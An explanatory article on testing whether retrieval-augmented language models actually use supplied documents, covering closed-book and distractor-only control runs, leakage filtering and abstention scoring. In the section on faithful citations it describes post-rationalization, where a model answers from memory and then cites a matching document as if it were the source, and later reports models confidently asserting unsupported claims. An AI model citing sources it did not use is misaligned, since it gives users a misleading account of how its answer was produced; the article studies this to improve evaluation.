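# Closed-book and distractor-only baselines as tests of whether language models use supplied documents

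## What are the control runs, and what does "grounded" mean?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents that look relevant to a question, the system adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. A model's own knowledge has gaps, goes out of date and comes without references. RAG is meant to make the model take its answer from the documents, where a user can check it.

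But the model also has parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can recall from training without any document in the prompt. (The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) So a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model got it from a document or recalled it from training. To distinguish the two, researchers do control runs, in which they ask the same question again with the documents removed, replaced or cut down.

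The difficulty already appears in the paper that introduced the method, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Lewis, Perez and colleagues joined a language model called BART to a searchable index of Wikipedia and tested the system on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. Of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer, the system got 11.8 percent right. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, since a system that can only copy words out of passages would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers may have come from clues in the passages, but some were probably recalled from training. They found one clear instance of recall in another task, when the system was writing a quiz clue about Hemingway that named *The Sun Also Rises*. The system relied on a passage that mentioned the novel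 as it began the title, then stopped favouring any passage. BART also completed the title when they gave it the words "The Sun" and no passages.

Later models did far better without the evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a judge model sort questions by whether the supplied text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, the leading models of 2024 were still correct 35 to 62 percent of the time. They attribute most of this to recall, but also point to yes/no questions, where a guess has even odds of being right, and to partial clues that the model can complete from memory. Some correct answers remained even after they removed every question that the model could answer with no documents.

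### Support and reliance

People use "grounded" in two senses. In the first, support, the document contains or implies the answer. In the second, reliance, the document caused the answer, so changing the document's content would change the answer.

Support is a relation between two texts, the answer and the document. A judge can check it without knowing how the answer was produced, even if whoever wrote the answer never saw the document. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defined this sense of "grounded" as "Attributable to Identified Sources". For question answering, as Joren and colleagues explain, the judge checks whether one proposition, which doesn't mention the model, is true: the answer to question *Q* is *A*, given the information in context *C*.

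Benchmarks mostly measure whether the supplied document supports the model's response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test that gives a model a document and tells it to answer from that document alone. Two judge models then read the response, and each passes it if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A model that ignored the instruction, answered from memory and happened to agree with the document would also pass. This is fine for a user who only wants to know whether the document supports the response, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the score as evidence that the model used the document.

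The same leaderboard has a separate test of parametric knowledge, but it can't serve as a control run for the document test. A control run has to repeat the same questions, and these two tests use different questions and different kinds of task. The difference between a model's two scores is therefore meaningless, as with the minus 7.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro, the top model overall when the paper appeared, which scored 69.0 percent on the document test and 76.4 percent on the parametric test.

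Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, combine support and reliance in a definition of a faithful citation. Suppose a model receives a set of documents, writes a statement and cites a document for it. The citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. The cited document is one of those supplied.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

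The first condition excludes invented references. The second is support, and most evaluations stop there. The third is reliance. (Other papers use "faithful" for support alone, so the word is no safer than "grounded".)

Their example shows why the third condition is hard to check. A model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's night-life. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the night-life document, the mistake is obvious. If it cites the document about the capital, it may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then found a document that matched. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and they found signs of it in a RAG model by planting the model's own words in other documents.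 Khan and Bhuyan (2026) have since repeated this test with an added control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

A model can also rely on a document that does not support its answer. For example, a document about the wrong year's event may cause the model to report that event as the right year's.

Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, and they offer two requirements that are more concrete. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach its statement by another route, such as memory. A model that relied on the original document might fall back on memory after the change and give the same answer. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

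Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, put the contrast as two questions, "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" They argue that answering the second requires examining the model's internal computation, not just its inputs and outputs. This is surely right for a single output, but several outputs from prompts that differ in a known way are better evidence. Their own study starts with such a comparison. They ran every question once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one, then looked inside the model for what had changed.

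### One question, four runs

The gold document is the supplied text that contains the information needed to answer the question. A distractor is a supplied document that does not contain the answer. A hard negative is a distractor that is on the same topic as the question and looks as if it might contain the answer.

There are four runs. In the closed-book run, the model gets the question with no documents and no search tools. In the distractor-only run, it gets distractors without the gold document. In the gold-only run, it gets only the gold document. In the full run, it gets the gold document among distractors, which is closest to what a working RAG system deals with.

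*Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) used all four. One of its questions, from Natural Questions, amounts to "Who played the halftime show at Super Bowl 50?" The game was in 2016. The shortest version of the gold document names Coldplay as headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Suppose the distractors are a passage about the 2015 show, which Katy Perry headlined, and one about the 2017 show, which Lady Gaga headlined. Both are hard negatives because they describe the same annual event in much the same words.

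Two hypothetical systems mark the extremes. The first, the reader, has no stored information about the Super Bowl and answers only from its prompt. The second, the recaller, learned about the 2016 show in training and answers from that, whatever its prompt contains.

In the closed-book run, the reader has no documents to answer from, so it should abstain by saying that it does not know or that the documents do not contain the answer. The recaller answers "Coldplay" from memory.

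Given only the distractors, a careful reader notices that the years are wrong and abstains again. A careless reader answers "Katy Perry" or "Lady Gaga". The recaller still answers "Coldplay".

Given only the gold document, both answer "Coldplay". In the full run both answer "Coldplay" again, provided that the reader picks the right passage.

So the two systems look the same in the run that most resembles real use, and differ only when the gold document is missing. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. A model that knows about Coldplay may still read the document when it has one, so a correct closed-book answer shows that the model can answer without the document, but doesn't show whether it uses the document when given one.

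| Run | What the prompt holds besides the question | What the run helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | The model already knew the answer |
| Distractor-only | Distractors | The distractors give the answer away |
| Gold-only | The gold document | The gold document is inadequate, or the model cannot use it even alone |
| Full | The gold document among distractors | Nothing by itself: this is the result that the other runs help to explain |

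The simplest summary figure from the closed-book run is the context gain, which is accuracy with the gold document minus closed-book accuracy. If a model gets 80 percent of questions right with the gold document and 60 percent without it, the context gain is 20 points. Some researchers instead use the closed-book run to filter questions. For the part of the leaderboard that tests models with a search tool, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

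The distractor-only run checks for answer leaks, where a supposed distractor gives the answer away. For Natural Questions, Bianchi and colleagues dropped every passage that contained the answer string. That filter removes a biography of Bruno Mars that mentions his appearance with Coldplay, but it would miss a passage that credits the 2016 show to "Chris Martin's band". A distractor-only score clearly above the closed-book score on the same questions suggests a leak. A high score alone does not prove one, because a model that recalls answers from memory also scores well in this run.

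The gold-only run tests whether the documents labelled as gold contain enough information to answer the questions, since the labelling may be wrong. Joren and colleagues examined Musique, a dataset of multi-step questions that comes with its own supporting snippets. Using a model as judge, they rated the supplied text insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. The gold-only run also shows what score one can reasonably expect in the full run. Bianchi and colleagues report gold-only scores between 70 and 86 percent for four models on Natural Questions. If a model scores 75 percent in the full run on that dataset, the distractors may therefore account for few or none of its errors.

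### Where the controls come from

Researchers withheld part of the input in tests before RAG existed. In 2018, two groups used this method to test datasets, and both found that models could often perform well without text that the tasks were supposed to require.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In some datasets it must also decide whether the two contradict each other. A model should not be able to do this without the premise. Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, across ten datasets, and compared it with always giving the most common label. The classifier did better on six of the ten. On SNLI, a large dataset with hypotheses written by crowd workers,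 its accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 34 percent for the most common label.

Part of the explanation was that certain words appeared mostly under one label, so a model could predict the label from a single word. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this shortcut from using knowledge about the world, which they regard as a more respectable way to answer without the premise. The same distinction applies to closed-book runs, where a model may answer "Coldplay" because it knows who played or because Coldplay is a good guess for any question about a famous British band.

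Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did the same for datasets in which a model answers questions about a passage. They made question-only versions by scrambling the passages, and passage-only versions by attaching random questions. Passage-only models scored above 50 percent on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of machine-generated exercises. On one bAbI task, a question-only model scored 91 percent, compared with 93 percent for a model given both the question and the passage.

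On two other datasets, models did much worse without the passage. On CNN, a set of news articles, accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to 25.6 percent with the question alone. All names in CNN are replaced with anonymous markers, which stops a model from using what it remembers about the people involved. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the score fell from 79.1 with the full input to 4.0 with the question alone. Kaushik and Lipton attributed this drop partly to the answer format, since a SQuAD model must pick its answer out of the passage and can hardly succeed without one. They urged researchers to publish such baselines with every new dataset and every claimed improvement.

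The closed-book run developed directly from the question-only baseline. In 2018, researchers trained a new model on the questions alone, which measured how far patterns in the dataset revealed the answers. Today they usually give the question alone to the model they are testing, so the main concern is what that model remembers.

The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They compared a system that can look things up to a student in an open-book exam, and a model with only its parameters to a student who has to memorize the material. They tested versions of Google's T5 on questions without supplying any documents. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1 for the smallest version (220 million parameters) to 50.1 for the largest (11 billion).

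Roberts and colleagues also checked how reliable such scores are by reading 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Twenty differed from the official answer only in phrasing, another 20 belonged to questions with incomplete answer keys, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them. The remaining 62 percent were real errors. They expected these scoring problems to affect systems with access to documents less, presumably because such systems tend to reuse the wording that the answer key came from. If they are right, strict string matching lowers closed-book accuracy more than accuracy with the gold document, and so overstates the context gain.

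## How much can a model answer with no documents?

In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models questions from popular RAG test sets without giving them any documents. The models got between 31 and 82 percent right, depending on the model and the test set. A closed-book score also depends on how the experimenter asks the questions.

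### From prompt to score

The experimenter removes the documents from the full run's prompt. The remaining text usually needs rewriting, because RAG prompts commonly tell the model to answer only from the documents. With no documents, the model can follow that instruction only by abstaining. A model that could name the Super Bowl 50 headliner from memory may then say it does not know. Such abstentions make the closed-book score too low and the context gain too high.

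*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) came close to this. Its questions are about long, invented case files, and every system gets the same prompt template, which describes what the model has been given and then adds, "Answer the question based only on this information." In the closed-book version, the description states that there is no case file and that the model should rely on prior knowledge and abstain unless it is confident. This contradicts the instruction to use only the information given. In practice, the three models abstained on only 15 to 20 percent of the questions and got most of the others wrong. But the cases were invented, so there was nothing to remember, and most of the questions were multiple choice. The same wording could do more harm with questions about real events.

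It is better to change as little as possible between the runs. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), for example, compares commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions. The OpenAI and Gemini products got an identical message, which told them to use the knowledge base and gave them wording for declining to answer. The model without retrieval got an equivalent message written for a system with no knowledge base. But permission to decline doesn't determine how often a system declines. The two products with identical instructions declined on 3.3 and 0.2 percent of questions, while a third product, which had no such instruction, declined on 11.1 percent. It is therefore better to report abstention rates alongside accuracy.

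The opposite problem arises when the experimenter rewrites too much. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) asked models English questions about articles in 18 languages. As a control, they asked 36 of the questions without the article. With the article, they told the model to use only the text and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.2. Without it, they told the model to use prior knowledge and its best judgment, and set the temperature to 0. The two runs therefore differ in three ways, as they acknowledge.

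The closed-book mean was 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Supplying the article raised the mean by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese, and only 0.006 in Fon, a West African language. Da Silva and Eicher take the small gain in Fon as a sign that models get little out of a Fon text. That may be so, but the difference in prompts could also explain it. A model that could not follow the Fon article was supposed to reply that the text did not support an answer, whereas without the article it was free to guess. Points lost by not guessing could therefore have offset points gained by reading. Running the Fon article with the prompt that allows guessing would help settle this.

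The control also adds little to the comparison between languages. The closed-book score is the same for all of them, so ranking languages by context gain is nearly the same as ranking them by their scores with the article. The control was small, with 143 valid answers from four models, and da Silva and Eicher report no margin of error.

A closed-book run also has to exclude search tools, which isn't always possible. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran Gemini through Antigravity, a program whose built-in tools could not be switched off. Of 400 calls in the main trial and its controls, 46 included a tool step. These steps probably had little effect on the results, since 42 of the 46 calls produced no answer.

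Under plain accuracy, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Some scoring rules remove that advantage. For questions with six options and one correct answer, Moharir and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, deduct 0.2 for a wrong one and give 0 for an abstention. A blind guess then earns 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 0.2 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining.

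Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions, shows how much guessing matters. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent. It scored 43 on the test's main index, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 24 percent wrong and either abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9 percent. That would mean it guessed, or was confidently mistaken, on most of what it did not know.

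Guesses succeed more often in some formats than in others. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge with the same 480 questions in two formats. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.4 percent closed-book when it chose from a list of answers, and 53.1 percent when it had to write its own. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, but a model may also recognize an answer it could not have produced. Open questions can be easy to guess too. For example, a model has an even chance of guessing which of two named films has the older director.

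On some datasets, a closed-book score partly measures a model's willingness to abstain, because abstaining can earn points. *AutoRAGBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes FEVER, a dataset in which a model must label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. With no documents, the third label is a natural way to abstain, and it is the right answer for some claims. Another of the paper's datasets includes unanswerable questions, for which abstaining is correct.

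Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer per question is a noisy measure. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, asked each question five times. The result depends on how the experimenter combines the answers. If a model has a 20 percent chance of getting a question right each time, its average score is 20 percent, but the chance of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts is 67 percent. The average is the right figure to compare with a single attempt in the full run. The chance of at least one correct answer is more useful for finding out whether the model has any access to the answer.

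Exact match gives a model credit only if its answer is the same as a reference answer, after small changes such as removing punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model gave). If the reference is "Coldplay" and the model writes "Coldplay and Beyoncé", the exact match score is 0, but F1 is 0.5 because precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. Because F1 includes partial credit, an average of 0.3 doesn't mean the model knew 30 percent of the answers.

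### SeedRG: the same questions with new names

Liu and colleagues use the closed-book run to judge benchmarks. They define two measures for a set of questions *Q*:

- Leakage error = Acc(*Q*, no documents)
- Answerability accuracy = Acc(*Q*, gold documents only) − Acc(*Q*, no documents)

One proposal is that a good RAG benchmark has a low leakage error, which is closed-book accuracy, and a high answerability accuracy, which is the context gain. The name "answerability accuracy" is a little misleading. If a model scores 95 percent with the gold documents and 90 percent without them, its answerability accuracy is only 5 points, though nearly every question is answerable.

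Their method, SeedRG, turns existing questions into questions about things that no model should have heard of:

1. A language model lists the entities in the question and its documents, and the relations between them. Liu and colleagues call this the reasoning graph.
2. It replaces each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as a band with another band.
3. The new names go into the question, the answer and the documents alike.
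4. A check confirms that the new reasoning graph has the same structure as the old one.
5. A model gets the new question three times with no documents. If any of its replies contains the answer, SeedRG rejects the item and tries other names.

One original question asks for the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer. A model correctly answered "Italian-Scottish" without documents. In the new version, the band is called "Mellow Vibes Harmony" and the correct answer is "Galician-Welsh", but the model answered "Unknown."

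The filter in step 5 is stricter than a single attempt, but it still misses some guessable questions. If the model answers a question correctly one time in five, it has a 51 percent chance of failing all three independent attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the question stays in. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to produce the benchmarks. If they also used it for the filtering, stronger models might still answer some of the questions from memory or by guessing.

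They applied SeedRG to three datasets. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (called WikiHop in their tables) have questions that need several facts, and QASC has multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after replacement.

| Model | Dataset | Closed-book, before → after | Gold-only, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | HotpotQA | 50.0 → 1.4 | 83.8 → 43.2 |
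| GPT-5 | WikiHop | 62.9 → 11.4 | 82.9 → 57.1 |
| GPT-5 | QASC | 75.0 → 14.0 | 93.0 → 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HotpotQA | 45.9 → 13.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | WikiHop | 38.6 → 12.9 | 92.9 → 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | QASC | 82.0 → 17.0 | 99.0 → 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HotpotQA | 31.1 → 4.1 | 81.1 → 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WikiHop | 40.0 → 5.7 | 81.4 → 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | QASC | 77.0 → 16.0 | 98.0 → 92.0 |

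The fall in closed-book accuracy is too large to be explained by sampling error, even though the samples are small (74 questions for HotpotQA, 70 for WikiHop and 100 for QASC). A HotpotQA score near 50 percent has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, and GPT-5 went from 37 correct answers to 1. The remaining QASC scores may be mostly guesswork, since each question has eight options and a blind guess is right 12.5 percent of the time.

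The abstract slightly overstates the result by reporting a reduction in leakage of "at least 78%". For Claude, the reduction was 71 percent on HotpotQA and 67 percent on WikiHop. The claim holds when the three models are averaged for each dataset, with reductions of 85, 79 and 80 percent.

The gold-only column is harder to interpret. Replacement was meant to prevent models from answering from memory while keeping the reading equally difficult, yet GPT-5's gold-only accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 84 to 43 percent. Either memory had been raising GPT-5's accuracy even when it had the gold documents, or the new items are harder or flawed.

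Memory is a plausible part of the answer. On the original questions, a model that misreads a document can still fall back on what it knows, and the new names take that away. But if memory were the whole story, QASC should have suffered most, because that is where GPT-5 had the highest closed-book score. Its gold-only accuracy there fell by only 8 points. (The answer options may have made up for some of the loss.)

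Flawed questions can't fully explain why GPT-5 missed 57 percent of the new HotpotQA questions either. Claude got 73 percent right with the gold documents, so at most about 27 percent are impossible to answer. Perhaps GPT-5 abstained more often when names were unfamiliar, or phrased its answers in ways that the scoring rejected. One would have to read its answers to find out.

Liu and colleagues offer inconclusive evidence that difficulty stayed the same. They rewrote the new documents from their reasoning graphs. Accuracy stayed close to the SeedRG level when they kept the relations intact, and fell when they scrambled them. This doesn't show that the new items are as easy to read as the originals, because both rewritten versions already had the new names. A document can keep the right structure and still contain a clumsy sentence or an old name that the replacement missed. Having people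 answer a sample of the new questions from the gold documents would be a more direct test.

There is a similar problem with the claim that SeedRG reveals differences between retrieval systems that the original benchmarks hide. Removing memory did not reliably make the systems easier to tell apart. It should help in principle, because better retrieval can improve results only on questions the model can't already answer. With GPT-5 on HotpotQA, the gap between the best and worst of four retrieval systems did grow, from 3 points to 18. But with Claude it grew only from 9 to 11, and on WikiHop it shrank for all three models (from 19 points to 10 for GPT-5).

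### Removing the questions that models can already answer

An easier approach is to keep the original questions except those that models can answer closed-book. Moharir and colleagues gave all 1,604 of their questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the case files, and removed any question that at least two of the three got right. They counted abstentions as failures. This removed 190 questions, or 11.8 percent, and left 1,414.

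They call this a contamination filter, but contamination can't be the main reason that models got these questions right, because the cases are invented. Luck explains some of the correct answers. If three models guess blindly and independently among six options, at least two of them will be right on about 7 percent of questions. But fewer than a quarter of the questions are of that type, so such luck explains only a small part of the 190. Clues in the wording probably explain more. One published example asks for the correct summary of an evidence trail, and only the correct option sets out all ten steps in order, so a test-taker who had never seen the case file might well choose it. The filter is useful against such questions too.

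After filtering, Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book accuracy of 5.7 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for the best system that had to work from the case files. They warn that the closed-book figure is "a downward-biased floor by construction", because they used the same three models to choose the questions and to produce the score. A model can be right on a remaining question only if the other two failed on it.

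This filtering can lower recorded scores substantially. Suppose that three models each have an independent 30 percent chance of answering any question correctly. The two-of-three rule, which drops questions that at least two models answer correctly, removes about 22 percent of the questions. On the rest, each model scores about 19 percent if the experimenter reuses the answers already collected. If the experimenter asked those questions again, each model would score 30 percent. If the filter used only one model, that model's recorded score on the remaining questions would be zero.

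So the closed-book score should come from the full, unfiltered set of questions, or at least from a model that wasn't used for filtering. On RECON, GPT-5.1 scored 4.1 percent on the questions left after filtering. Its score on the full set would be at most about 15 percent, which assumes it got all 190 removed questions right.

Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. The remaining questions are the ones models answer worst without documents, so the context gain on them will usually be larger than on everyday questions, many of which a model can answer from memory.

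*RAG-Stress* (2026) sorts the questions instead of discarding any, separating those each model answered correctly in the closed-book run (its known questions) from the rest. Accuracy with unedited documents is measured on the whole set, and the known questions are used to test whether an edited document can mislead the model. This keeps more information, but each model has a different list of known questions. If one model is misled less often than another, that may be because their lists differ.

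### Why closed-book scores rise over time

Any filter reflects the models the experimenter used, and later models may know more. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the benchmark's questions were first selected to be hard for GPT-4. A later, partial round of filtering favoured questions that were also hard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on this fixed set of questions rose from 54.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent with Gemini 3 Pro.

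Liu and colleagues call this kind of change benchmark ageing. As researchers reuse a benchmark, its questions and answers spread across the web and into training data, so newer models can answer more of the questions without documents. This is plausible, but their experiment does not measure it, since they tested each of the three models only once. Scores could also rise for other reasons. A newer model may have memorized more of Wikipedia, even if the benchmark was not in its training data. And if the benchmark's makers chose questions that older models got wrong, those models' scores are artificially low, for the same reason as in RECON.

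Handa and Azad's closed-book results suggest that a model's age only partly explains how well it answers without documents. They tested ten models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest average F1, 0.426. Llama-3.3-70B was second with 0.337, well ahead of the newer but smaller Gemma-4-31B with 0.251. Llama-3.1-8B was last with 0.106. The ten models' average F1 on MuSiQue was also lower for questions with more steps, falling from 0.192 for two-step questions to 0.114 for four-step ones.

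Handa and Azad also reworded each question as a list of clues, which gives some indication of whether models had memorized the questions. A model that had learned a question and its answer word for word should score much lower after the rewording. Average F1 fell only from 0.230 to 0.205, and Gemma-4-31B's score barely changed. This suggests that at least the larger models had learned the underlying facts, though a model could also have learned the test answers in a form that still works when the question is reworded.

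Benchmark ageing makes context gains from different years hard to compare, whatever its cause. Suppose an older model scores 50 percent closed-book and 84 percent with the gold document, and a newer one scores 70 and 84 percent. The context gain has dropped from 34 points to 14, but that is not evidence that the newer model uses the document less.

One remedy is to keep making new questions. Liu and colleagues generated four versions of WikiHop with SeedRG and tested GPT-5 on each, and the same retrieval systems ranked best and worst every time. But scores from different versions are not directly comparable, so researchers tracking progress have to rerun older models on each new version.

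## What does a model do when it gets only distractors?

The distractor-only run checks the test material for answer leaks and shows how the model behaves when search has failed, as it often does in real use. The leak check has to come first, because an answer that seems to come from the model's memory may have come from a carelessly chosen distractor.

### Checking the distractors for leaks

The simplest check is a string match, which rejects any document that contains the reference answer. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) filters real passages this way. But a string match misses the same answer in other words, such as "Chris Martin's band" for Coldplay, and can miss it in another format. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "August 13, 1896" does not match "13 August 1896". String matching also rejects harmless documents. If the answer is "1987",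 it rejects every document that mentions that year for any reason.

A second check can catch paraphrases of the answer by using an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) rejected a passage if it contained the answer string or entailed the sentence "the answer to {question} is {answer}".

Joren and colleagues used 115 deliberately hard, human-labelled cases to measure how well such methods recognize a text with enough information to answer the question.

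| Method | Flagged texts that really were sufficient | Sufficient texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| String match | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Entailment model | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, with one worked example | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Each of the first two methods, used alone, missed about a quarter of the sufficient texts. The comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because they look only for the reference answer, while a text counted as sufficient even if it supported a different one. Amiraz and colleagues combined the same entailment model with string matching, which should catch more sufficient texts than either does alone.

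A third check has a model try to answer the question from the candidate document. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a candidate's title and abstract. If it produced an answer, a second call compared that answer with the reference, and a match disqualified the document. The remaining documents then went through a reviewer model, a whole-word string match and a human check. These later steps matter because the documents are 10 to 40 pages long, and an answer on page 30 may not be in the abstract.

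This check can also reject clean documents, because the checking model may already know the answer. Asking it the same question without a document would help identify these cases. If it still answers correctly, its success with the document isn't evidence that the document leaks the answer.

One can also show the checking model the reference answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) does this for machine-written distractors, asking the model whether each distractor states or implies the answer, even in paraphrase. The reliability of such a check depends on the model used. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used language models to look for relevant passages among the supposed hard negatives in training data for search systems. Three people then judged 670 of the query-passage pairs, and GPT-4o agreed with them substantially more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Some distractors taken from search results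 can be expected to contain the answer, because search engines are designed to rank passages that answer the question highest.

Checking distractors one at a time misses clues that reveal the answer only when combined. Suppose the question is how old Beyoncé was when she appeared at Super Bowl 50. One distractor gives her date of birth, 4 September 1981, and another gives the date of the game, 7 February 2016. Neither contains or entails "34", but a model with both can work it out. The checker therefore has to read all the distractors together.

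Another option is to remove everything close to the gold document. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used 100 questions about a handbook of criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria. If the gold passage was in section 5.7.3, for example, they removed all of section 5.7. This makes it less likely that the remaining passages contain the answer, but it may also remove the most confusing distractors, which would make the test easier than a real search failure.

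*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used dates instead. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki for the video game Minecraft documented only after 31 March 2025, while the searchable pages all date from before then. A verifier model searched the old pages for each missing fact and for an answer to each question. The researchers also reviewed every unanswerable question, dropped 21 malformed ones, and found none that the old pages answered.

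Even so, models got some of these questions right. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8 percent without any documents, counting partial credit, although its training data ended before any of the new pages existed. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to guesses from older game rules. For example, a model may guess that new copper tools accept the same enchantments as iron ones. They compared this score with those of models whose training cut-offs are unknown. None scored higher, so they found no evidence that those models had learned the new pages.

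Comparing the distractor-only run with the closed-book run accounts for such guesses. The comparison is best made question by question, because distractors can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and those losses may hide a leak in the average score. Questions that the model gets wrong closed-book but right with distractors are the ones to inspect by hand.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Once the distractors are clean, there are four main outcomes. Take the Super Bowl 50 question again, with passages about the 2015 and 2017 shows:

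- The model abstains.
- It recalls the right answer, "Coldplay".
- It gives a wrong answer from memory, such as "Maroon 5", who are in neither passage.
- It takes a wrong answer from a distractor, such as "Katy Perry".

Accuracy counts only the second outcome. The three invented models below each answered 100 questions and got the same score.

| Model | Abstains | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Wrong, from a distractor | Accuracy |
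|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| B | 5 | 30 | 55 | 10 | 30% |
| C | 5 | 30 | 5 | 60 | 30% |

Model A usually abstains. Model B mostly gives wrong answers unrelated to the documents. Model C takes its answers from the documents, so better search would help it more. Adding the abstention rate distinguishes A from the other two, but B and C still have the same scores.

The experimenter has to trace the wrong answers to separate those two. If the model answers "Katy Perry" with the distractors and something else closed-book, the distractor probably supplied the answer. If it answers "Katy Perry" both times, memory is enough to explain it. Some wrong answers will match neither the distractors nor the closed-book answer, and counting them separately is more accurate than assigning them to either source. Right answers that the model could not give closed-book should also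 be counted separately, since they may come from luck, a partial clue or a leak.

Whether recall is a good outcome depends on the prompt. Answering "Coldplay" from memory violates an instruction to use only the documents, but it is what the user wants if the prompt allows outside knowledge.

Thakur and colleagues distinguish one more type of response, which they call premise denial. One of their questions asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the item is newer than the documents. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. The second reply is a confident claim for which the model had no evidence, though a lenient scorer might count both replies as abstentions. With one round of retrieval, premise denials made up 13.8 percent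 of responses to the unanswerable questions.

### How often do models abstain?

No page in the collection answers those unanswerable questions, so a run with retrieval gives the model only distractors. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17.1 percent of the questions with no documents and 56.4 percent with five retrieved passages. So the irrelevant passages mostly helped models abstain when they lacked the answer.

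Individual models varied widely around these averages. Qwen3-Next abstained correctly on 13.0 percent of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87.7 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, tried to answer only 78.7 percent of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B did better overall, abstaining correctly on 83.3 percent and trying to answer 95.7 percent of the answerable questions. A model can score perfectly in a distractor-only run by never answering, so its abstention rate means little unless we also know how often it abstains on questions it should answer.

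Larger models answered more accurately, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant relation between size and correct abstention. Reasoning also had no consistent effect once the models had documents. It raised correct abstention from 35.0 to 63.4 percent for Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 83.3 to 65.0 percent for Gemma 4 31B.

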